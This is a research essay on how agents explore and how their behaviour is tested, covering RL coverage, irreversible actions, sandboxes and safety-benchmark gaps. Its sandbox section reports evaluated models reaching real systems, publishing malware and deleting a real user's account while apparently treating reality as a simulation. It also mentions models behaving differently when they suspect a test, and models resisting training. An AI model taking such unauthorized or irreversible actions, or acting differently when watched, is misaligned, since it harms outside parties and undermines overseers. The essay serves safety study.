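In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a rare action becomes learnable. They trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After two failures with the key, switching tools is the better choice. They controlled how often the model would try a timely switch by setting how often the training games showed one.

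When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the games, 9 of 10 reinforcement learning runs with small groups learned it. At 1 in 232 or less, none of 90 runs did. Training also cut the model's small initial probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

The best predictor of a run's success was the number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, calculated from the base model before training. A run had a 10% chance of learning the switch with about 10 such groups, a 50% chance with 35, and a 90% chance with 80. Larger groups did worse on the same budget of 102,400 attempts, since a second success in a group adds little. Nine of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

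With groups of 16, a behavior with probability 1 in 10,000 would appear in about 10 groups on that budget. If it always earned the reward and the same law applied, the model would learn it in roughly one run in ten. But the threshold of 35 is specific to these puzzles and this training method, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters.

Most runs learned to switch tools either for all nine tested pairs of tool and obstacle or for none. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on one of the obstacles, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. A network can therefore learn to take an action in a situation where it has never tried that action, which a Q-table cannot do. Requiring the learner to try every action in every state is too strict for such a model, but nobody yet has an equally precise condition to replace it.

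### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can do?

Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce and reduces the range of problems it can solve. They measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the percentages on its training problems changed as follows:

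| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 |

On problems outside the training set, pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9. The trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition, all among the 23 that the base model solved. Less varied output only partly explained the drop. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly.

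*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model solved 29 problems only after training, but the base model could solve all 29 within 64 samples. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), GRPO lost 6.3 per cent of the problems that the base model could solve but gained 5.4 per cent, so the set of solvable problems shifted more than it shrank.

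*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from. Most of the change in pass@1 came from whether the trained model finished in time when the starting model often ran out of tokens before answering, and mainly from more correct answers when the starting model usually finished. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to pass@1. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5 per cent of those wins held up.

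Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They applied reinforcement learning directly to early versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. Narrowing appeared only when they first trained the model on worked solutions, so they attribute it to that earlier stage. This can't explain the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, who also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. The two findings may still be compatible, because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often overtook the trained ones only at tens or hundreds of attempts.

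Liu offers a proof that narrowing is unavoidable under certain assumptions. The model chooses among strategies, each of which is the only way to solve some of the problems. The strategies' probabilities add up to one, so making one strategy more likely makes another less likely, and the model solves the problems that depend on that other strategy less often. Suppose the office agent can deliver a report by sharing a file, which works only for colleagues, or by mail, which works only for outsiders. If 90 per cent of recipients are colleagues, moving from an even split to 90 per cent sharing raises the average success rate from 50 to 82 per cent, but success with outsiders falls from 50 to 10 per cent.

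A competent agent would look at the recipient first. Liu's model rules this out by using the same strategy probabilities for every problem. Liu proves that the effect disappears under idealized training if each problem has its own policy. A language model falls between these two cases because it can respond to the prompt but uses the same weights for all prompts. The theorem also fails if one strategy is at least as good as the others everywhere.

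*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close the task is to what the base model can already do. Counting successful groups is a way to measure a similar idea, at least in small models. With four to eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, which none had learned before.

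Part of the dispute is about what "can" means. A base model with an untruncated softmax gives every finite answer some probability, so training can't produce an answer that was strictly impossible before. The evidence concerns what appears within a few hundred attempts. It shows that training makes some behavior rarer, but not that any behavior has gone, because an action with probability 1 in 1,000 is missing from 256 samples 77 per cent of the time.

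### A learner that generates its own data

An offline learner's coverage stays the same while it learns, but an on-policy learner such as GRPO generates new data after every update. The on-policy learner's coverage depends on its current policy, which depends on what it sampled earlier.

Suppose the office agent deletes the backup once in 10,000 attempts, and the trainer samples 512 attempts per update. If the probability stayed constant, a deletion would appear about once in 20 updates. But if training rewards the other tools, and each update without a deletion lowers the probability by 10 per cent, the expected number of deletions over an endless training run is about 0.5. There is a 60 per cent chance that none ever occurs, even though the probability is positive at every update, as it was for the increasingly cautious agent. A measurement taken before training would greatly overstate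 how often the agent deletes the backup during training.

Success in training makes further success more likely. In the puzzle experiments, after 100 training steps with each problem repeated eight times, the chance of a winning switch on those problems had grown about sixfold. Splitting the same budget into eight separate runs lost this progress because each run started again from the base model. Only 3 of 10 such sets produced a run that learned the switch, compared with 9 of 10 single runs.

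Data from outside can break the loop. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, did widen the range of problems the learning model could solve. This works only if the stronger model already produces the missing behavior. For actions that no available model takes, the developer still has to rely on forced actions, dense rewards and chosen resets.

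The assumption that training has tried every action is partly an assumption about the model being trained. A developer can check part of it by counting how often each tool appeared in training and how often rewards differed within the groups where it appeared. But these counts still depend on which actions the model chose. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes models that researchers built and that selectively resisted such training.

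## What if an action cannot be undone?

Methods that make an agent explore assume it can try an action, see the result and carry on. Some actions don't allow this. If the office agent deletes the only backup and nobody can restore it, the agent will never again be in an office that has one, so it can't learn anything more about how to act there.

### Ergodicity and traps

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call an environment ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, which means it can eventually recover from every mistake. Singh and colleagues assume ergodicity for their GLIE learners. Moldovan and Abbeel object that researchers present this assumption as a harmless technicality, although ergodicity rarely holds in practical problems. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot take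 off again.

A single irreversible action is enough to break ergodicity. Once the agent deletes the office's backup, it is trapped in the states without one. Suppose the agent picks its ten tools at random. Each tool is equally likely to be the last one it tries for the first time, so there is only a one in ten chance that it tries the other nine before it deletes the backup. After the deletion, the convergence theorem for Q-learning no longer covers the states with a backup.

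The agent also can't work out beforehand whether the deletion is worth trying. Imagine two offices that look identical until the agent deletes the backup, and in which it earns 0.5 per step until then. After the deletion, it earns 1 per step forever in the first office, where deletion frees up space, and nothing ever again in the second. An agent that never deletes earns 0.5 per step less than it could have in the first office, and one that deletes earns 0.5 per step less than it could have in the second. If the agent decides by tossing a coin, the average shortfall is 0.25 per step in each office. Experience from before the deletion doesn't help, so the agent needs either outside information or a less ambitious goal.

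### An agent that tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a result about an agent that keeps the ambitious goal. At each step the agent acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, with probabilities that may depend on the whole history. The only restriction on the environment is that a computer program can calculate these probabilities to any desired accuracy, so the environment may contain traps and its rules may change over time. The environment never restarts.

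The value of a policy at a given moment is the discounted reward it can expect from then on, scaled so that maximal reward forever has value 1. Cohen and colleagues take two definitions of long-run success from earlier work by Lattimore and Hutter:

- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero with probability one.
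- An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero. Such an agent may still do badly at increasingly rare moments.

Both definitions measure the best possible value from the agent's current position. An office agent that has deleted the backup can still satisfy them, because a perfect policy would have no backup either. Low regret is harder to achieve, because it also counts what the agent lost by deleting the backup.

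The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven". The agent's value must never approach 1, so no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards forever. The agent may still receive the maximal reward infinitely often, but not nearly all the time.

Under this assumption, they prove a "Try Everything" lemma. The lemma covers any situation that a program can recognize and that recurs infinitely often, any program for choosing actions, and any number of steps m. With probability one, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow the chosen program for m steps from that situation infinitely often. This resembles strong fairness extended from single options to sequences of actions, except that it follows from the agent's goal and doesn't have to be assumed.

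The proof is easiest to follow for a single action, such as deleting a backup when the disk is full.

1. Suppose the disk fills up infinitely often but the agent deletes a backup on a full disk only n times.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until deletion number n + 1, after which every reward is maximal forever. A program can calculate its probabilities too, so it belongs to the class.
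3. The agent never makes that deletion, so it has the same experience in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second environment, deleting a backup has value 1 whenever the disk is full. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1 by some fixed margin from some point on. The gap therefore doesn't shrink to zero, and the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal after all.

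No evidence from past attempts can release the agent from trying again, because the reward might always begin with the next attempt.

The lemma implies the theorem that, for any event, with probability one, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed program would cause the event within a fixed number of steps, with at least some fixed probability ε. By the lemma, the agent follows that program infinitely often, and each attempt multiplies the chance that the event has still not happened by at most 1 − ε. If ε is 5 per cent, this chance is below 0.6 per cent after 100 attempts and keeps falling towards zero.

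A slightly weaker version holds for weakly optimal agents. It covers only situations that make up a positive share of all steps in the long run, so an event that is accessible only at ever rarer moments may never happen.

### What "destroyed or incapacitated" means

The paper's title comes from applying the theorem to the event that the agent is destroyed. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave destruction undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything it observes. The other outcome is that destruction becomes inaccessible to the agent, in which case they call the agent "incapacitated". They reason that a capable agent in the real world can normally bring about its own destruction, so an agent that can't must have lost much of its ability. They acknowledge that this reasoning doesn't apply to a chess program, and that an event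 could become inaccessible for obscure reasons largely unrelated to incapacity.

For the office agent and the last backup, the theorem means that the agent either deletes the backup at some point or loses the opportunity, perhaps because an administrator withdraws the deletion tool. The theorem doesn't predict which will happen, or when. Without the tool, the agent could still do all its other work. The theorem applies equally to welcome events. Cohen and colleagues describe the destruction as an accident that results from exploring, so it involves no hostile intent.

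The theorem does not apply to agents with weaker goals. One such agent is AIXI, an idealized agent that starts with a prior belief over all computable environments and maximizes its expected reward. Cohen and colleagues show how such an agent can stop exploring. In their example, one action always earns 1/2. The other earns nothing before some unknown date and 1 at every step after it, and the agent initially believes there is a 50 per cent chance that the date will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and earns nothing, the chance that the date will ever come is only 1 in 103. Trying again then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent keeps choosing the safe 1/2, even though it may be missing a higher reward.

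The theorem doesn't imply that the office agent will destroy anything, because a language model trained with GRPO isn't guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. But the theorem does mean that no developer can guarantee both that an agent will eventually behave optimally in every environment and that it will never cause a disaster it is still able to cause.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

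Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent explore, but only with policies from which it can probably return. Suppose someone may call the agent back at a random time. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy that would then take the agent back to its home state with probability at least δ, such as 0.99. They don't require certainty because there is nearly always a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system.

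The return policy has to work even when the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Suppose a file can be restored only from archive A in one possible office and only from archive B in another, and choosing the wrong archive destroys the file. If the two offices are equally likely, the file can be restored in either one, but the agent would choose the right archive only half the time. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of forbidden states or actions isn't enough to define safety, because safety also depends on how many times an action is taken. A tool with a small chance of breaking the server may be acceptable to use once but not a thousand times.

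Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The paper's algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that it can check. It plans as if the agent were in the average of all the environments it considers possible, and subtracts a penalty wherever those environments differ. For example, if a restore tool is equally likely to work always or never, the true chance of recovery is 50 per cent. The penalty is also 50 percentage points, so the algorithm counts the chance as zero. The safety guarantee still holds, but the agent may refuse exploration that would have been acceptable. In experiments that included a simulated Martian landscape, the algorithm still explored better than classical methods that ignore safety.

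The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the agent's beliefs. If the office agent wrongly believes that a nightly copy exists, it will treat a deletion as recoverable. The risk can also accumulate, because the algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats the current state as the new home. A hundred plans that each carry a 1 per cent risk of a permanent mistake could add up to a 63 per cent risk.

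*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) provides similar guarantees with less computation, in environments where each action has a fixed result. The agent starts with a set of states known to be safe and tries a new action only once it knows the action satisfies the safety constraint. Under either method, an office agent with accurate beliefs would not delete the last backup, so it would never learn whether deleting it was a good idea.

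### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues leave exploration to a mentor, which can be a person or an existing program that the developer trusts. Their agent, Mentee, sometimes lets the mentor choose the action and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected reward. Mentee is more likely to defer when the expected information gain from watching the mentor is higher, whether about the environment or the mentor's habits. Because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. In the long run, its expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's would be.

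Mentee may do better than its mentor, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The theorem also doesn't show that Mentee is safe overall. Mentee explores only through the mentor, but when it follows its own judgment, it may generalize badly and cause the disaster the mentor was avoiding.

A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this if the mentor can recognize the danger, because it interferes less with a successful agent. But they think that in complex environments, a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar. For example, an administrator who would never think of a series of 15 tool calls might fail to see why it was dangerous.

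In one experiment, Mentee moved through a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The comparison with the other agents shows how valuable a good mentor is, but it doesn't show that Mentee learns better from the same information, since only Mentee had access to the mentor.

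Asking for help moves the coverage requirement from the agent to the mentor. Cohen and colleagues describe a related result by Kosoy for environments with finitely many states. Kosoy's agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. Its total loss stays finite if the mentor always has a positive probability of choosing the best action. This requirement on the mentor is a support condition, like the one for evaluating a new policy from old logs.

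*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) strengthens the safety guarantee that such an agent can have. Earlier bounds implied that the average chance of catastrophe per step goes to zero as the run gets longer, which can be far too weak if the catastrophe is permanent. If the average falls as 1/√T over T steps, it is 1 in 1,000 for a run of a million steps, and a catastrophe somewhere in the run is practically certain. The 2024 algorithm makes the total chance of catastrophe over the whole run go to zero as the run gets longer.

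*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to earning high reward in environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. The agent asks a mentor for help and applies what it learns to similar states. Both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, without any resets. If the number of questions grew as the square root of the number of steps, for instance, the agent would ask about 1,000 questions in a million steps. The questions become rarer, but the agent may never stop needing a mentor. It also needs a reliable measure of similarity, so that it doesn't treat permission to delete a temporary folder as permission to delete the backup just because the two requests look alike.

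### Sandboxes and simulators

Developers usually avoid the problem by letting the agent practice on a copy. A simulator imitates the real environment, while a sandbox is an isolated computer system where the agent can run real software. Resets make either copy ergodic, because they let the agent return to the start even from the states without a backup.

Results from the copy apply to the real office only if the two behave alike. For reversible actions, a tester can check this by sending the same message or writing the same file in both places and comparing what happens. Checking deletion this way would destroy the real backup, unless the tester builds a second real office for the test. The copy's accuracy is therefore hardest to confirm for irreversible actions, which are the reason the copy is needed.

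A reset also removes the lasting damage that a deletion would do in the real office, so training will discourage deletion only if the reward accounts for that damage.

### When the sandbox is open to the world

A sandbox also has to keep the agent's actions inside. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. In six of them, models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The test instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the incident that Anthropic considered most serious in its impact, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, malware that a model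 had published ran on 15 outside systems.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which a model read one person's private information. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity. The later assessment also found that the model in the database incident had deleted a real user's account, which restarting the test could not restore.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access open. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, spread across 10 of those runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both with the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. In the most serious case, an agent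 tried to get harmful code into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm and stresses that no agent broke out of the sandbox.

These incidents also affect what testers can conclude about coverage. Some of AISI's agents left accounts and materials on the internet that later agents found and used. AISI could give each agent a fresh machine but couldn't reset the internet, so later runs didn't all begin from the same state, and testers can't treat them as independent samples.

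### Does an agent behave the same way in a copy?

Even a perfect copy of the office would give misleading results if the agent acted differently because it believed it was in a copy. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures because the models appeared to believe that the real systems were simulated. It later withdrew its strong claims about what the models believed and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

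Anthropic restarted models from points in the original transcripts and changed what they read to see what would make them stop. An internal research model had originally stopped its attack after recognizing a real company, but it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns from that point. It always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never when the inserted statement was that the internet was simulated. Mythos 5 was less responsive and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Signs that the target was real made little difference to Claude Opus 4.7, but signs that the model lacked permission had more effect.

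Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but suggests that training in simulators may contribute, because models that have practiced mainly in simulations may tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless, dishonest or destructive actions by saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

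Anthropic then built a simulated version of the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 per cent and 33 per cent of runs, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic therefore treats the percentages with caution, and adds that its automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior.

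Rates of irreversible actions measured in a simulated copy can be too high or too low. An office agent may delete a simulated backup because it has correctly concluded that no real data are at stake, or it may leave the backup alone because it has recognized a test and behaves better when tested.

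## How much of an agent's behaviour can a test suite exercise?

An agent has far more possible runs than anyone can test. Software testers have long faced the same problem with ordinary programs. They either make assumptions under which a finite set of tests is conclusive, or calculate a coverage score and accept that some behaviour goes untested.

### When a finite test suite is conclusive

Conformance testing checks whether a system behaves as its specification requires. The specification is a finite state machine that gives an output and a next state for every input in each state. The tester can't look inside the system, so they can only compare its outputs with the specified ones.

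Without further assumptions, no finite test suite can show that an agent will always behave correctly. A program might handle 1,000 messages correctly and delete the backup at the 1,001st. Such a program needs about 1,000 internal states to count the messages, so a tester who knows that the system has at most eight states can rule it out. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) calls assumptions of this kind testability hypotheses, and explains that testers need a strong one to reach a conclusion after finitely many experiments.

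Suppose the specification has 5 states and 10 possible inputs, and the system is deterministic with at most 8 states. If the system differs from the specification, some sequence of at most 5 + 8 − 1 = 12 inputs will reveal it, but there are 10^12 sequences of 12 inputs. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) describes a family of methods that need fewer tests. In a typical method, the tester brings the system to each of the 5 specified states, applies every sequence of 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 inputs, and then applies a few short sequences that tell the specified states apart. With at most four of these short sequences, the suite has no more than 5 × 10,000 × 4 = 200,000 tests. Each additional state the system might have multiplies this maximum by ten.

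### The complete testing assumption

The office agent can respond differently to the same message. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) points out that testers of such nondeterministic systems may have to run the same test many times. Under the complete testing assumption, they know when to stop. The version used in *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models* (2021) is that applying an input sequence a known number of times, k, reveals every response the system can give to it.

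Suppose k is 100, and in 100 runs the agent has answered the message about the full disk by reading a file or sending mail, but never by deleting the backup. Under the complete testing assumption, the tester can conclude that deletion is not a possible response to that message. By running every test 100 times, the tester gets the complete set of responses to each one and can compare it with the set that the specification allows. The assumption is a fairness assumption with a limit on the number of runs, and a new response logged on the 101st run would refute it by showing that k was too small.

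The difficulty is choosing k. If the agent deletes the backup with probability 1/100 each time it reads the message, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 runs contain no deletion. As with finitary fairness, no finite k is certain to be enough for an agent that chooses at random, so the tester has to settle for a high probability of seeing every response. If each possible response has a probability of at least p, then k runs miss a given response with probability at most (1 − p)^k. To keep this below an error rate ε, the tester needs

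k ≥ log ε / log(1 − p)

*ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) builds this calculation into a testing tool for Python programs. With ε = 0.02, the tool runs a test 390 times if p is 1/100 and 4,004 times if p is 1/1,024. If ten responses each have a probability of at least 1/100, seeing all ten with the same confidence takes at most 619 runs.

The tester has to supply p, and the tool doesn't accept zero. As *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) notes, the required number of runs goes to infinity as the probability of failure goes to zero. Test results can't provide the lower bound, because 390 runs without a deletion are compatible with a probability of zero and with one in a million. A tester who overestimates p will do too few runs. If the tester assumes 1/100 but the true probability is 1/1,000, the 390 runs have only a 32 per cent chance of showing a deletion. A script that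 picks among ten tools at random gives each a probability of 1/10 by design, but a language model guarantees no useful minimum probability for a whole tool call.

*Coverage Games for Testing Nondeterministic Systems* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2013) describes what a tester can guarantee without any such assumption. It treats testing as a game in which the tester tries to visit as many parts of the system as possible and the system responds in ways that keep that number low. If the office agent can always read a file instead of deleting the backup, the tester cannot guarantee that deletion will be exercised. Even with a complete map of the system, deciding whether the guaranteed coverage is below a given number is NP-complete.

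### Statement and branch coverage

Most developers measure how much of the program their tests run rather than trying to prove conformance. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that at least one test executes. Branch coverage is the share of the program's decision outcomes that the tests produce.

Suppose the office software has a rule that refuses a deletion if the user is not an administrator. A test with an ordinary user executes every statement in the rule, so statement coverage is 100 per cent, even though no test has checked that an administrator's deletion goes ahead. Branch coverage would be only 50 per cent, because it also counts the untested administrator case.

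Both measures are of little use for testing the language model itself, because the network performs much the same calculations whichever tool it chooses, and a single request can execute nearly all of the model's code. The measures are more useful for testing the harness, the ordinary software around the model that manages its context, runs its tool calls and enforces restrictions.

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how well developers had tested the harnesses of ten widely used open-source agents. It focused on code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that checks a proposed tool call. On average, the developers' tests executed 44 per cent of the lines in this code and 41 per cent of the branches. In a sample of 700 decisions from this code, the tests never reached half of them and produced every outcome for only 26 per cent. The sample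 included 30 policy guards, which decide whether an action is permitted, and the tests fully covered 15 of them.

### Combination coverage

For an agent, the order of tool calls can matter as much as the calls themselves. The table shows how quickly the requirements grow for the office agent and gives an example of a failure that each could miss.

| What the tests include | Number | Fewest 20-call runs | A failure the tests could miss |
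|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool | 10 | 1 | Deleting the backup just after writing a file damages the new file |
| Every ordered pair of consecutive calls | 100 | 6 | The agent deletes the backup after two failed writes in a row |
| Every ordered triple of consecutive calls | 1,000 | 56 | The agent queries the customer database, writes a file, searches mail for an address and sends the file to an outsider |
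| Every sequence of 20 calls | 10^20 | 10^20 | The agent deletes the backup when it is the last surviving copy |

A test suite that covers every sequence can still miss the last failure, because the sequences don't include the tools' arguments or the state of the office.

The run counts assume that the tester chooses the calls, so the first three rows may be harder to cover than they look. A script that makes the calls in a set order tests the tools and the harness, but not the agent's choices. To test those, the tester has to find tasks that lead the agent to make each pair of calls itself, which may be impossible for some pairs.

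The tester controls the situation in which the agent acts. Combination coverage, also called t-way coverage, usually applies to the conditions that make up that situation. It requires that for any t conditions, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. Suppose the tester lists ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the disk is full, whether only one backup exists and whether the manager is away. There are 1,024 possible situations, but 6 well-chosen tests can cover every combination of values for any two conditions, and 12 can do so for any three.

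The case for keeping t small is that a few conditions in combination are often enough to cause a failure, as Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo reported in 2004 for software in several fields. If the office agent deletes the backup only when the disk is full, one backup exists and the manager is away, the 6 situations may not include this combination, but the 12 do. An agent whose responses vary randomly may not fail every time it is tested in that situation. If it deletes the backup in 1 per cent of those runs, the tester needs 390 runs of each situation for a 98 per cent chance of seeing the failure, or 4,680 runs across the 12.

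*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes combination coverage for language models as imperfect and hard to interpret. One likely reason is that nobody has a complete list of the conditions that affect an agent's behaviour. The agent might respond to the wording of a message or to something it read ten steps earlier, and a test suite can't combine conditions that the tester never listed.

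### Neuron coverage

Researchers also tried to measure coverage inside the neural network. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 with DeepXplore, a tool for testing image classifiers and other networks. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input, much as a program statement counts as covered if at least one test executes it. Other researchers later proposed finer versions. One divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and requires the tests, between them, to reach every section.

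The analogy between neurons and program statements is weak. A neuron contributes to many different outputs, and its effect depends on the activity of other neurons. If ten routine office requests each activate a different tenth of the network, they reach full neuron coverage without showing what the agent does when the disk is full.

Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that, in their experiments, generating tests to increase neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs, and predictions more biased towards particular answers. A developer who aimed for higher coverage could therefore end up with a worse test suite.

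### How SafeAudit looks for gaps in safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, so an agent that passes it may still behave unsafely in cases the benchmark leaves out. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a way to look for such cases. Its system, SafeAudit, generates new tests for the same simulated environment and tools, and checks whether rules based on the benchmark would have prevented the unsafe behaviour.

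SafeAudit generates tests in two stages. A language model first lists 25 kinds of workflow that a real user might trigger, each with a chain of tool calls and a point where the agent could go wrong. The agent might choose silently between two search results, rely on outdated information, or fail to check whether an action worked. The model then turns each workflow into 20 cases with different users, business settings and degrees of delegation, for a total of 500 cases per environment. In one example, a user asks the agent to forward confidential financial documents to the head of billing. The contact search returns both an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends the documents to the contractor.

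The second part of the method, called rule-resistance, measures how many of these cases the benchmark fails to cover.

1. A language model writes a safety rule for each benchmark case. The rule begins with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" and is meant to prevent the unsafe behavior in that case.
2. A program selects a small set of rules that together make the agent safe on all the benchmark cases, and people remove the duplicates. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this left between 7 and 20 rules per environment.
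3. SafeAudit runs the generated cases with one rule after another in the agent's instructions. As soon as a judge model rates the agent's behavior in a case as safe, SafeAudit drops that case.
4. The cases that remain are uncovered. The uncovered rate is their share of all the generated cases.

Chen and colleagues applied SafeAudit to four environments from each of three benchmarks: Agent-SafetyBench, AgentHarm and ToolSafety. The table gives the average uncovered rate over each benchmark's four environments, in per cent.

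| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60.3 | 59.1 | 19.6 |
| AgentHarm | 15.9 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| ToolSafety | 60.0 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

The paper's main finding is that existing benchmarks miss more than 20 per cent of unsafe behavior. The average over all 36 combinations of model and environment is 31 per cent, but the rates range from 5.6 to 78.0 per cent, and 17 of the 36 are below 20 per cent, including every result for AgentHarm. The rate was higher with SafeAudit than with two simpler ways of generating tests in 31 of the 36 combinations.

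Chen and colleagues also tested five stronger models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B) in five Agent-SafetyBench environments. GPT-5 had the lowest rates, from 6.6 to 13.4 per cent, and Qwen3-32B had the highest, from 27.8 to 46.4 per cent.

### What the uncovered rate measures

These results are good evidence that an agent can pass a benchmark and still be unsafe in the same environment, but much weaker evidence about how complete the benchmarks are.

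The uncovered rate depends on the generator, which is instructed to write workflows that simple rules would not easily block and to discard any that they would. It is also instructed to include messages implying that someone has already checked the details, which push the agent to skip its own check. A rate of 20 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the agent would act unsafely in 20 per cent of ordinary tasks, or that the benchmark covers the other 80 per cent of unsafe behaviour.

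The uncovered rate also depends on how well the agent applies the rules. In the same email environment of Agent-SafetyBench, it is 9.8 per cent for GPT-5 and 45 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rates partly to its being better at generalizing the rules to new cases. An agent may thus act unsafely because the benchmark contains nothing similar, or because the agent failed to apply a rule that the benchmark provided.

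A language model judges the outcomes. The main judge classifies agents' behaviour with 91.5 per cent accuracy, according to the paper. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4.1, the rate for email fell from 56.4 to 45.8 per cent, and the rate for a banking environment rose from 37.8 to 43.6 per cent. Under both judges, SafeAudit found more uncovered cases than the simplest alternative, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the percentages.

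Randomness may also lower the rate, because one safe run is enough to remove a case. Suppose an agent acts unsafely in 90 per cent of its attempts at a case, whichever rule it has. After 12 rules, the case has only a 28 per cent chance of still being on the list. SafeAudit would therefore tend to miss behaviour that is dangerous but intermittent.

Chen and colleagues plot the uncovered rate against the number of generated tests. The rate rises as the number grows from 10 to 100 and then levels off. They don't claim to measure absolute completeness, because the space of possible unsafe interactions has no limit. The uncovered rate is a share of the generated cases, so it will level off once the generator keeps producing the same mix of cases, no matter how many kinds of unsafe behaviour it has never produced.

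### Newer criteria for agents

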